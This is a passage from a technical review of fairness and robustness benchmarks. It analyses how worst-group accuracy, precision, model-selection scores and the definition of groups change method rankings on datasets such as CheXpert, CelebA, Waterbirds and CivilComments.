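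Good scores on two overlapping groups also don't guarantee good results for comments that belong to both. Koh and colleagues warn that models might do poorly on comments mentioning several identities, but there are too few of these to measure accuracy well. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) compares false-positive rates across all combinations of religions mentioned in a comment, and gives small combinations less weight because their estimates are noisy. This weighting makes the score more stable, but a serious failure on a rare combination has little effect on it. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) avoids the overlap in one experiment by using only four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions Black identity. Its worst-group scores in that experiment therefore don't cover failures specific to the other seven identities.

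## SubpopBench: worst-group accuracy against precision, and the metric used to pick a model

SubpopBench (Yang et al., 2023) reports ten scores for every method on every dataset, whereas WILDS has one official metric for each dataset. On several datasets, the methods with the highest worst-group accuracy have some of the lowest precision, so the two scores rank the same models in nearly opposite orders. Rankings also depend on which validation score researchers use to choose the version of a model to test.

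### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Six of the datasets contain everyday photographs (including Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++), two contain text (MultiNLI and CivilComments), and four are medical (three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes). The algorithms include ERM, group DRO, JTT, LfF, DFR and several methods for imbalanced classes. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds.

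They repeated the comparison in three settings, which differ in who has attribute labels:

- With labels in both training and validation data, they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best result each algorithm could reach.
- With labels only in the validation data, they chose models by worst-group validation accuracy.
- With no attribute labels at all, they chose models by worst-class validation accuracy, the lower of the two accuracies in a two-class task.

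When the training data has no attribute labels, methods that need groups treat each class as a group. Group DRO then minimizes the loss on the worst class, and DFR refits the last layer on class-balanced data.

Besides spurious correlations, the benchmark includes datasets with rare classes, rare attributes, or attributes that appear only in the test set. Rebalancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. It did not change worst-group accuracy where the main problem was rare attributes, and lowered it by 0.4 points where the test attributes were new.

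Later papers have used SubpopBench's scores as baselines, as To and colleagues did for Waterbirds, and other researchers have reanalysed them to see whether the same methods do best on each dataset. The per-dataset tables are a safer source than the summary table, which differs from them on three datasets. On the clinical notes, for example, the summary table lists a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% for ERM without attribute labels, but the per-dataset table lists 24.2%. DFR's average lead over ERM across all 12 datasets is 6.3 points with the summary scores and 9.3 with the per-dataset scores.

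### Where precision falls as worst-group accuracy rises

SubpopBench reports worst-class precision, the lowest share of correct answers among a model's predictions of any one class. On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between this metric and worst-group accuracy, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off. Group-balanced accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy.

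The detailed scores show how much this depends on the dataset. The table compares ERM with DFR, both trained and selected without attribute labels. Each cell shows ERM first and DFR second, in percent. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are chest X-ray collections from Stanford and Boston. The MIMICNotes task is to predict from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the decision threshold.

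| Dataset | Rarer class, share of training data | Worst-group accuracy | Group-balanced accuracy | Worst-class precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 10 | 41.7 → 75.8 | 69.5 → 78.8 | 42.3 → 28.6 | 85.4 → 86.0 |
| MIMICNotes | 10 | 24.2 → 67.3 | 62.2 → 73.1 | 60.3 → 21.0 | 85.2 → 81.0 |
| CelebA | 15 | 57.6 → 73.7 | 85.6 → 89.0 | 76.3 → 69.4 | 98.4 → 98.2 |
| Waterbirds | 23 | 69.1 → 89.0 | 83.1 → 91.2 | 60.7 → 78.3 | 91.0 → 96.8 |
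| MIMIC-CXR | 40 | 68.6 → 67.1 | 77.3 → 77.1 | 71.2 → 72.1 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

On the first three datasets, DFR gains at least 16 points of worst-group accuracy but loses between 7 and 39 points of precision. The reversal on CelebA also occurs with other methods. JTT has the highest worst-class precision of any method in this setting (82.9%) but the lowest worst-group accuracy (48.3%).

Waterbirds shows the opposite pattern. Of all the methods, ERM scores lowest on both measures and DFR scores highest, so choosing DFR over ERM involves no trade-off. On MIMIC-CXR, the two methods differ only slightly on either measure.

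Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, because all the examples in a group share one label. Precision has no equivalent within a single group, because false alarms come from groups with a different label. SubpopBench calculates precision for each class with all attribute values pooled, so two models with equal worst-class precision could have very different distributions of false alarms across patients, for example by sex or race.

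### One model at two thresholds

Worst-group accuracy and precision can conflict without any change in what the model has learned. For example, a model could classify a hypothetical test set of 100 positive and 900 negative examples twice, first with a strict threshold for predicting "positive" and then with a looser one.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
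| False alarms | 20 of 900 | 150 of 900 |
| Precision on positives | 75% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy on positives | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on negatives | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Lower of the two class accuracies | 60% | 83.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 84% |

If each class counts as one group, loosening the threshold raises worst-group accuracy by 23 points and halves precision. The model finds 30 more positives but also raises 130 more false alarms. Because there are so many negatives, those false alarms lower accuracy on negatives by only 14 points, but they outnumber the correct positive predictions. Group-balanced accuracy also rises, from 78.9% to 86.7%, as it does in the benchmark.

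### Precision and the share of positives

Precision also changes when the class shares in the test set change, even if the model is equally accurate on each class. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives, $r$ the accuracy on positives and $f$ the fraction of negatives that set off a false alarm. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The strict threshold has $r = 0.60$ and $f = 0.022$, and the loose one has $r = 0.90$ and $f = 0.167$. Only $\pi$ changes in the table.

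| Share of positives | Strict: precision on positives | Strict: precision on negatives | Loose: precision on positives | Loose: precision on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 99.6% | 5.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 75.0% | 95.7% | 37.5% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 71.0% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

The strict threshold always has the higher precision on positives, because that order depends only on the ratio $f/r$. The order on worst-class precision can reverse, because the class with the lowest precision can change. When a tenth of the examples are positive, the strict threshold has the higher worst-class precision, at 75.0% against 37.5%. With equal classes, the strict threshold's worst class is the negative one, and the loose threshold is ahead, at 84.4% against 71.0%. The two tie at about 40% positives. Using a loose threshold to improve worst-group accuracy therefore lowers worst-class precision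 only if one class is fairly rare.

This matters for chest X-rays because hospital collections contain far more disease than a screening programme would. About 90% of CheXpert images show some abnormality. The positive label is "No Finding", so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model clears. The published overall and class-balanced accuracies imply that ERM recognizes about 47% of healthy patients and 93% of ill ones, while DFR recognizes about 80% and 79%. Among 1,000 CheXpert patients, ERM would correctly clear 47 healthy people and wrongly clear about 61 ill ones. DFR would clear 80 healthy people and about 189 ill ones, and its precision is low because it wrongly clears three times as many ill patients as ERM.

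If only 10% of the people in a screening programme are ill and both models keep the same accuracy on each class, "ill" becomes the rare class and the one with the lowest precision. ERM would flag 93 ill people and about 480 healthy ones, a precision of 16%. DFR would flag 79 ill people and about 184 healthy ones, a precision of 30%. Moving the same two models from the hospital to screening therefore changes which one has the higher worst-class precision, from ERM to DFR.

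The assumption of equal accuracy is probably optimistic, since people who come for screening tend to have milder disease. Even if it held, worst-class precision measured on hospital images would be a poor guide to screening. Someone planning a screening programme should recalculate precision for the expected share of ill people and also count missed cases, which neither precision figure for the "ill" class includes.

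### How fundamental the trade-off is

For a fixed set of scores, some trade-off is unavoidable, because loosening the threshold can never reduce the number of positives found or the number of false alarms, and it usually lowers precision. Yang and colleagues make a broader claim, because they compare models from different training methods. These models could differ in how well they separate the classes as well as in their thresholds.

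On CheXpert, the differences between methods come mostly from the classification threshold. Without attribute labels, 12 of the 17 methods have an AUROC between 85.4% and 86.6%, so they separate the two classes about equally well. As worst-group accuracy rises from 36.0% to 75.8% across these 12, worst-class precision falls almost steadily from 47.3% to 28.6%. ERM and LDAM, which gives rare classes a larger margin in training, have high precision but low worst-group accuracy, while DFR and group DRO have the reverse. The five methods with a lower AUROC, including JTT and LfF, mostly score poorly on both measures. JTT trails group DRO by 14 points on worst-group accuracy and by almost 6 on precision.

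The comparison is even cleaner on the clinical notes, where balanced softmax, a method that corrects the training loss for class sizes, has an AUROC of 85.4% and ERM has 85.2%. Balanced softmax has a much higher worst-group accuracy (73.1% against 24.2%) but a much lower worst-class precision (26.5% against 60.3%). A threshold change would probably close most of the gap, as it did when Seo and Han moved ERM's threshold on CelebA. These figures don't prove that the two models would then make the same predictions, because models with the same AUROC can still make different mistakes.

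Calibration follows a similar pattern on CheXpert. Expected calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from its actual success rate, so lower is better. It is 5.0% for ERM and 21.3% for group DRO. Class balancing trains a model as if the classes were equally common, so the model overestimates the probability of the rare one. Yang and colleagues list calibration error among the measures that correlate negatively with worst-group accuracy, which means that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to be better calibrated. The scores of ERM and group DRO instead suggest a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration.

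The threshold explanation only partly accounts for the results on CXRMultisite, a third X-ray dataset. Yang and colleagues subsampled two collections so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Only about 1.7% of the patients have pneumonia. ERM never predicts pneumonia, so its worst-group accuracy is zero despite an AUROC of 93.1%. Class-level group DRO does predict it and reaches a class-balanced accuracy of 90.4%, but its worst-group accuracy is still zero.

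A rule that looked only at the hospital would score almost the same as Group DRO. It would get 90% of each class right, with a group-balanced accuracy of 50% and a precision of about 13%. Group DRO gets 90.2% overall accuracy, 50.2% group-balanced accuracy and 13.6% worst-class precision. The model has apparently learned to recognize the hospital, and it would need better features to fix that, because no single threshold can.

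Calling the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision "fundamental" is therefore too strong. A developer who has one model and can only move its threshold does face the trade-off. Between methods, it appears where one class is rare and the methods differ mainly in how readily they predict that class. DFR's results on Waterbirds show that a method can improve both measures when it separates the classes better. A fairer comparison would tune each method's threshold to reach the same worst-group accuracy on validation data before comparing precision.

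### Choosing a checkpoint without group labels

The same conflict affects model selection. Yang and colleagues took training runs of many methods and selected a checkpoint from each, using different validation scores that don't require attribute labels. They compared the worst-group test accuracy of these checkpoints with that of an oracle, which picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how far accuracy fell below the oracle's on average, in percentage points, for six representative datasets in the first column and all 12 in the second.

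| Validation score | Six datasets | All 12 | CheXpert | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 | 30.9 | 18.6 |

The invented example explains the order. If the strict and loose versions were two checkpoints, selecting by overall accuracy would give the strict one, by 94% to 84%, although its worst-class accuracy is 23 points lower. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would give the loose one. AUROC couldn't separate them because it would be the same for both. The disadvantage of selecting by overall accuracy is largest on datasets with a rare class. It nearly disappears on MetaShift, a cat-and-dog dataset with classes of similar size, where selecting by overall accuracy loses 1.9 points and selecting by worst-class accuracy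 loses 1.5.

Worst-class accuracy is less reliable for picking a model when the worst group is a small part of its class. Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so a model can fail on most of them and still have high accuracy on blond people overall. On CXRMultisite, where predicting the label from the hospital is correct for 90% of each class, selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 6.9 points.

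Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels in the validation data may be unnecessary if the selection score is good, because removing them lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average. However, the changes on some individual datasets were large. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments for methods trained without attribute labels, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

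| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting | 69.9 (0.6) | 59.3 (1.1) |
| Group DRO (on classes) | 69.5 (0.7) | 61.5 (1.8) |
| DFR | 66.5 (0.2) | 64.4 (0.1) |
| JTT | 64.3 (1.5) | 51.0 (4.2) |
| ERM | 63.2 (1.2) | 63.2 (1.2) |

ERM moves from last to second because its score stays the same while the others fall. Class reweighting leads ERM by 6.7 points in the first column and trails it by 3.9 in the second. Both columns report the same test metric on the same test set, so the selection score alone caused the reversal.

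### Group labels in training and in validation

Idrissi and colleagues had already found that group labels matter more for selecting models than for training them. They compared ERM, JTT, group DRO and the four balancing schemes on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations and ran each one five times. They selected models by worst-group validation accuracy and, separately, by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The last column is the first column minus the published losses in accuracy.

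| Method | Group labels in training? | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |

Selecting models by average accuracy lowers every method's score by at least 10 points. Using group labels in training makes less difference, since the best method that trains with them leads the best method that doesn't by only 4.3 points. Class reweighting scores 76.2% when it uses group labels only to select the model, almost 11 points more than group DRO when it uses them only for training. A developer who can label only a few thousand images by group should therefore label the validation data first.

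Selecting models by average accuracy also changes the ranking of methods. Group subsampling overtakes group DRO, class reweighting overtakes group reweighting, and ERM overtakes JTT. JTT's ability to train without group labels is therefore of limited use if the validation set has no group labels.

The first column also supports the paper's case for simple balancing. Group subsampling is within 1.7 points of group DRO, and class reweighting beats JTT by 2.1 points. Among methods that use the same training labels, tests found significant differences in only two cases. Class subsampling did badly on CivilComments, with 51.2%, and group DRO was best on MultiNLI, with 78.0% against 69.6% for the next method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better on MultiNLI because the negation words help a classifier on only a small proportion of the examples.

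SubpopBench reproduces much of this result with different code and a smaller tuning budget. When attribute labels were available throughout, group reweighting scored higher than group DRO on Waterbirds (86.9% to 78.6%), CelebA (89.7% to 89.0%) and CivilComments (72.5% to 70.6%). Group DRO again scored higher on MultiNLI (76.0% to 68.8%). Group reweighting's lead on CelebA is no larger than the spread between runs. These scores come from the setting that selected models on test data.

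Group subsampling also took less time to train, at about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT. It was the least sensitive to training length and the strength of the weight penalty. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak weight penalties and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, while every other method lost between 6.5 and 12. This may explain why it lost the least when models were selected by average accuracy, since a poorly chosen stopping point does it less harm.

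## Changing the number and definition of groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on how many groups the test set has and how researchers define them. As the number of groups grows, the lowest measured accuracy tends to fall, even for a classifier whose true accuracy is the same on every group. Changing the groups used in training can also change whether a method beats ERM.

### From four groups to 144

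In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built datasets that let researchers vary the number of groups. They started from 12 image collections with 20 classes each, on subjects such as birds, aircraft, plants and textures. They then used style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the colours and textures of another picture, to make a version of every photograph in each of 20 styles, such as "autumn leaves" and "thunder". Choosing $K$ classes and $K$ styles gives $K^2$ groups.

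In the training set, each class has one dominant style. The $K$ groups that pair a class with its dominant style keep all their images, and the other $K(K-1)$ groups keep only a fraction of theirs (10% in the main comparison). The validation and test sets are balanced across styles. Mussard and colleagues trained the seven methods that Idrissi and colleagues compared on eight of the datasets, with $K$ set to 2, 4, 8 and 12.

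ERM caught up with the other methods as $K$ grew, and at $K=12$ neither JTT nor the two class-balancing methods significantly beat it on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that seeing more styles in each class makes a network rely less on style. But in this design the spurious correlation also weakens as $K$ grows, so the results can't separate the effect of more styles from that of a weaker correlation. If each minority group keeps 10% of its images, the dominant style makes up $1/(1+0.1(K-1))$ of its class, which is 91% at $K=2$ and 48% at $K=12$. On the texture and aircraft datasets, worst-group accuracy also fell close to zero at high $K$, where any methods would look alike.

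The ranking also changed among the methods that train with group labels. With four groups, group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on the dog and plant-disease datasets, but with 64 groups, group subsampling scored higher than group DRO.

### Why the lowest score falls

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% on every group, and each group has 100 test images. The measured accuracy of each group then has a standard error of 3.6 points, so some groups will score above 85% by chance and others below. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores, so it tends to fall further below 85% as the number of groups increases.

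Mussard and colleagues model the group accuracies as independent random variables with mean $a$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and give the expected minimum of $n$ groups as

$$a - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

This approximation holds for normally distributed errors and very large $n$, but it overstates the drop at realistic numbers of groups. The table compares it with the expected minimum for normal errors, in percent.

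| Groups | Expected minimum | Large-$n$ formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.3 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 78.7 | 76.6 |
| 64 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| 144 | 75.6 | 73.7 |

Going from 4 to 64 groups lowers the expected minimum score from about 81% to 77%, even with the same classifier. Larger groups reduce this drop; with 400 images in each of the 64 groups, the expected minimum score would be about 81%.

The assumption that groups are independent is doubtful for Stylized Meta-Album, because the test groups of one class contain the same photographs in different styles. A hard-to-recognize photograph probably lowers the score in several groups at once, so 64 groups behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

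Mussard and colleagues also argue that adding groups can only lower worst-group accuracy. That holds in their model, but their experiments also change the training set. When they tuned group subsampling by worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on the test set rose on four of six datasets as $K$ went from 2 to 4. It then fell on all six at $K=8$, from 69.4% to 21.5% on the aircraft images. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large, so some of the new groups must have been much harder.

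### Bias and noise in a ranking

If two methods have the same true accuracy on every group, the lowest measured group accuracy understates their true worst-group accuracy by the same amount on average. This bias makes scores from tests with different numbers of groups hard to compare, but it doesn't favour either method.

Noise can still put one of two equally good methods ahead. With 64 groups of 100 images and a true accuracy of 85% in each, the lowest measured group accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The difference between the two methods' lowest accuracies has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points if their errors are independent, and less if they fail on the same images, as similar networks often do.

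The bias can also differ between methods. Suppose method A has a true accuracy of 85% on all 64 groups, while method B has 80% on one group and 92% on the others. A's true worst-group accuracy is 5 points higher. But any of A's 64 groups can score low by chance, so its expected measured minimum is about 77%. B's measured minimum nearly always comes from its one weak group, so its expected value stays close to 80%. The test would usually rank B first. The measured minimum therefore penalizes methods that have many groups near their lowest accuracy, including methods that succeed in equalizing accuracy across groups.

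### Choosing a model by its three worst groups

The same noise affects model selection. Mussard and colleagues searched for hyperparameters with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of earlier settings to choose the next one. If most settings have a worst-group validation accuracy near zero, or if the score varies by chance, it gives the search little useful information. They propose selecting by the mean accuracy of the $M$ worst groups instead, with $M=3$ in their experiments, and keeping ordinary worst-group accuracy as the test measure.

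The table gives the worst-group test accuracy of group subsampling at $K=8$ under three selection rules. Each figure is a mean over 50 runs, with its standard error in brackets.

| Dataset | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.3 (3.4) | 84.2 (3.2) | 94.2 (0.2) |
| Plants | 64.3 (1.6) | 59.5 (1.0) | 66.9 (1.0) |
| Aerial scenes | 56.9 (1.1) | 55.5 (1.6) | 59.1 (1.2) |
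| Dogs | 31.2 (1.4) | 34.9 (1.5) | 34.3 (1.4) |
| Aircraft | 19.8 (2.1) | 21.5 (1.1) | 22.7 (2.3) |
| Textures | 5.4 (0.8) | 4.3 (0.9) | 6.6 (1.0) |

On five of the six datasets, selecting by the three worst groups gave a better result than selecting by the single worst group. The gains on birds (10 points) and plants (7 points) are large compared with the standard errors, and the other three gains are less certain. With 4 or 16 groups, neither rule was consistently better.

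Selecting by average accuracy beat selecting by worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, every method lost at least 10 points when selected by average accuracy, but those datasets had 4 to 16 groups. With 64 groups, worst-group accuracy may be too noisy to select by, even when it is the quantity the researcher wants to improve.

Averaging the accuracies of the three lowest groups reduces the score's variance more than its downward bias. In the example with 64 equally accurate groups, the expected average is about 78%, only a percentage point above the expected minimum. Mussard and colleagues tested this average only with group subsampling, so its effect on the ranking of methods is unknown.

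### Small groups in CelebA and NICO++

CelebA's test set has 19,962 images, but only 180 show blond men, so each of those images changes accuracy in that group by 0.56 points. Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 88.9% for group DRO, 83.3% for group reweighting and 47.8% for ERM, which correspond to 160, 150 and 86 correct answers out of 180. They gave standard errors of 2.3, 2.8 and 3.7 points, based on the size of the group.

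ERM is clearly last. The other two methods differ by ten men, or about one and a half standard errors if their mistakes are independent. In Seo and Han's results, the three methods trained with group labels differed by at most 0.8 points, which is less than two men. As with the rare species in iWildCam, the spread between training runs doesn't include this uncertainty.

The downward bias is small on CelebA because each of the other three groups has at least 2,480 test images. Their accuracies therefore have standard errors of roughly half a percentage point, and none is likely to become the worst group by chance.

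NICO++, an image dataset in SubpopBench, is more prone to both problems. Yang and colleagues list 60 classes, six attribute values and 17,483 test images, which gives an average of about 49 images for each of the 360 possible groups. If every group had exactly 49 images and a true accuracy of 85%, the expected worst-group score would be only about 70%.

However, the largest group in the training set has 811 images and the smallest has none. If the test set is similarly uneven, a few images could determine the worst-group score. A group with four images can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% has an 11% chance of getting at least two of the four wrong. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one scores 50% or less is 69%.

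A worst-group score of exactly 25.0% or 33.3% that doesn't vary between random seeds would be a warning sign, since it could mean one correct answer out of four or three. Such a score is a poor estimate of accuracy on new pictures, even though its standard deviation is zero. Anyone who ranks methods on NICO++ should first count the images in the smallest test groups.

### One task, many groupings

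Researchers also have to decide which attributes define the groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the task and the test set fixed and changed only the groups that each method used in training. They compared group DRO and group resampling with two methods that change the model itself: DomainInd, which gives each group its own final classifier, and CFair, which learns features that look alike across groups.

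Each of the four adapted datasets has a label, a shortcut attribute that is spuriously correlated with the label, and a second attribute that is not.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

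The shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training examples with one value of the second attribute and in 80% of those with the other. In the test set, all eight combinations of label, shortcut and second attribute are equally common. The design is based on a real case where a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex and balancing the sexes in training didn't help. Later research traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which were more common in the X-rays of one sex.

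The design makes the second attribute look like the problem. In CheXpert, ERM's validation accuracy differed by 11.6 points between male and female patients, but only 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. A developer who noticed these gaps would probably group the data by sex.

The table shows accuracy for whichever value of the second attribute has lower accuracy, averaged over the four datasets and over group DRO and resampling. Standard deviations are in brackets.

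| Groups used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Label, shortcut and second attribute | 79.2 (1.3) |
| Label and shortcut | 77.9 (2.0) |
| Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting | 77.2 (2.0) |
| Label and shortcut, half of the group labels corrupted | 74.1 (1.6) |
| None (ERM) | 70.5 (2.5) |
| Label and second attribute | 69.9 (1.6) |
| Label only | 69.6 (2.2) |
| Shortcut only | 69.6 (1.9) |
| Second attribute only | 69.4 (2.4) |
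| Random groups | 69.3 (2.0) |

Grouping by label and shortcut raised accuracy by 7 points. Grouping by the second attribute gave no benefit and did about as well as random groups, even though the table reports accuracy across that attribute. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not a sufficient reason to train with those groups, and their results support this.

The evidence that poor groupings do worse than ERM is weaker for these two methods, because all the losses in the table are about a point, which is less than the standard deviations. The other methods had larger losses, and CFair lost up to 14 points of AUROC on MNIST when it used the second attribute. Alloula and colleagues report that this grouping did harm in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for.

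DomainInd and CFair need both labels in every group, so the useful grouping for them was by shortcut alone, which raised DomainInd's AUROC on CheXpert by 7 points. A grouping that suits one kind of method may therefore be useless for another, and a comparison that gives all methods the same groups can favour some of them.

### Which groupings can restore the test distribution

The groups' shares of the training set explain most of the pattern. The second attribute divides the data into two halves, each containing four combinations of label and shortcut. These combinations make up 23.75%, 23.75%, 1.25% and 1.25% of the whole training set in one half, and 20%, 20%, 5% and 5% in the other. In the test set, each of the eight groups makes up 12.5%.

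1. Resampling by the second attribute gives each half equal weight. The halves are already equal, so the training data stay exactly as they were. The same is true of resampling by the label, by the shortcut, or by the label and second attribute together.
2. Resampling by label and shortcut gives each of those four groups 25%. The overall correlation between label and shortcut disappears. But 80% of the bias-conflicting examples still come from one half of the data, so the shortcut matches the label in 73% of examples in one half and 36% in the other.
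3. Resampling by all three gives each combination 12.5%, as in the test set.

Alloula and colleagues summarize the remaining mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their published values equal

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ after resampling. (Their written formula has the two distributions in the opposite order.) The divergence is 0.527 for the original data, 0.113 with groups based on label and shortcut, and zero with all three attributes. Lower divergence went with higher AUROC on all four datasets, with correlations of between 0.73 and 0.97 in size.

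Those correlations are less informative than they look because 14 of the 15 groupings fall into two clusters, six with a divergence of 0.527 and eight with divergences between 0.113 and 0.189. The result is strong evidence that groups must separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples, but it hardly tests whether small differences in divergence matter. The result also depends on the proportions chosen for the training data. If one sex had been rare, resampling by sex would have changed the data and might have had some effect.

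The choice of groups also affects model selection. JTT trains without group labels, but Alloula and colleagues tried different validation groups for choosing its settings. On CheXpert, JTT reached an AUROC of 79.1% when they selected by groups of label and shortcut, and 68.2% when they used all eight combinations. ERM reached 74.0%, so JTT ranks above or below ERM depending on the validation groups. The eight-way grouping was the best for training, but this experiment had only 3,225 usable CheXpert images, and the rarest combinations may have had too few validation images to choose settings reliably.

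### Training groups and test groups

Adding groups affects training and testing differently. When Alloula and colleagues randomly split each label-shortcut group in two, group DRO and resampling did about as well as before. Using finer categories in CivilComments, such as mentions of Christianity instead of any religion, also made no significant difference. Randomly splitting the test groups would leave the classifier unchanged but lower its expected worst-group score.

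In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on 64 groups but still measured accuracy on the original four. Accuracy was 78.9% instead of 86.7%. The experiment also replaced gender with a rough proxy, so the lower score doesn't show that 64 groups are too many.

If blond men were the worst group both times, the drop is also only 14 people, since the scores correspond to 142 and 156 correct answers out of 180. That difference is about two standard errors. If Sagawa and colleagues had scored the model on all 64 groups, the result would probably have been lower, and much of the drop could have come from tiny test groups.

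### Changing the examples inside a group

High worst-group accuracy does not guarantee accuracy when the distribution within a group shifts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) modifies existing benchmarks to create such shifts. In the modified Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In the modified CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in training and all of them do in testing.

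They also extended group DRO to prepare for these shifts. For each training example, the new method moves the network's last-layer features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the moved features. The maximum distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, because a small sample represents its group less reliably. On the original Waterbirds data, the features of a waterbird on land can move about eight times as far as those of a landbird on land.

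The table shows worst-group accuracy for this method and four others. LISA trains on blends of two images, and PDE starts with a balanced subset of the data and gradually adds the rest. This version of DFR refits the last layer on training data instead of held-out data.

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
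| New method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 | 89.2 | 79.1 |
| DFR | 80.7 | 50.3 | 90.2 | 89.2 |

On CelebA, PDE falls from first place to fourth, although its score on the shifted test has a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs. The new method moves from second place to first, with a lead of more than 11 points. On Waterbirds, the five methods are within 1.6 points of each other on the original test but spread over almost 15 points on the shifted one.

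The change barely affects training-weighted accuracy. Group DRO lost 29.5 points on its worst group in CelebA, but its average fell only from 92.6% to 92.4% because blond men have a weight of less than 1%.

The exact drops are uncertain. Jo and colleagues reran the methods on the shifted data but took most of the original scores from earlier papers. They also describe blond men with glasses as rare in every part of CelebA. If the shifted test had 50 of them, for example, an accuracy of 66% would have a standard error of almost 7 points. The new method's lead on these tests is less surprising than the sharp drops for methods that had looked equally robust, because the new method was designed for shifts within groups and Jo and colleagues tuned it on simulated shifts.

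### Corrected Waterbirds labels

Group DRO and the new method both scored higher on the shifted Waterbirds test than on the original, although the shift should make the task harder. The cause is a labelling error in the original dataset, which Jo and colleagues corrected when they built the shifted version. The original labels three landbirds, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. A text search probably caused the mistake, because terns are on the list of seabirds and all three names contain the letters "tern".

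They then corrected the labels in the unshifted dataset as well and retrained the two methods.

| Method | Original labels | Corrected labels | Corrected and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 90.8 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 |

With correct labels throughout, the shift lowers worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points for the new method and 2.4 points for group DRO. Their order doesn't change, but the correction alone widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 1.0 points. The other three methods have no corrected baseline, so the earlier table probably understates how much the shift hurt them.

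The error also affects other Waterbirds results. The bird photographs cover 200 species, so the three mislabelled species account for about 87 of the 5,794 test images, or nearly 7% of those labelled as waterbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on the waterbird groups. The training labels contain the same mistake, so a model can score higher by learning it. The 94.1% that To and colleagues reported for their ensemble may depend partly on classifying meadowlarks as waterbirds.

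## Waterbirds against NICO++: benchmarks that disagree under one metric

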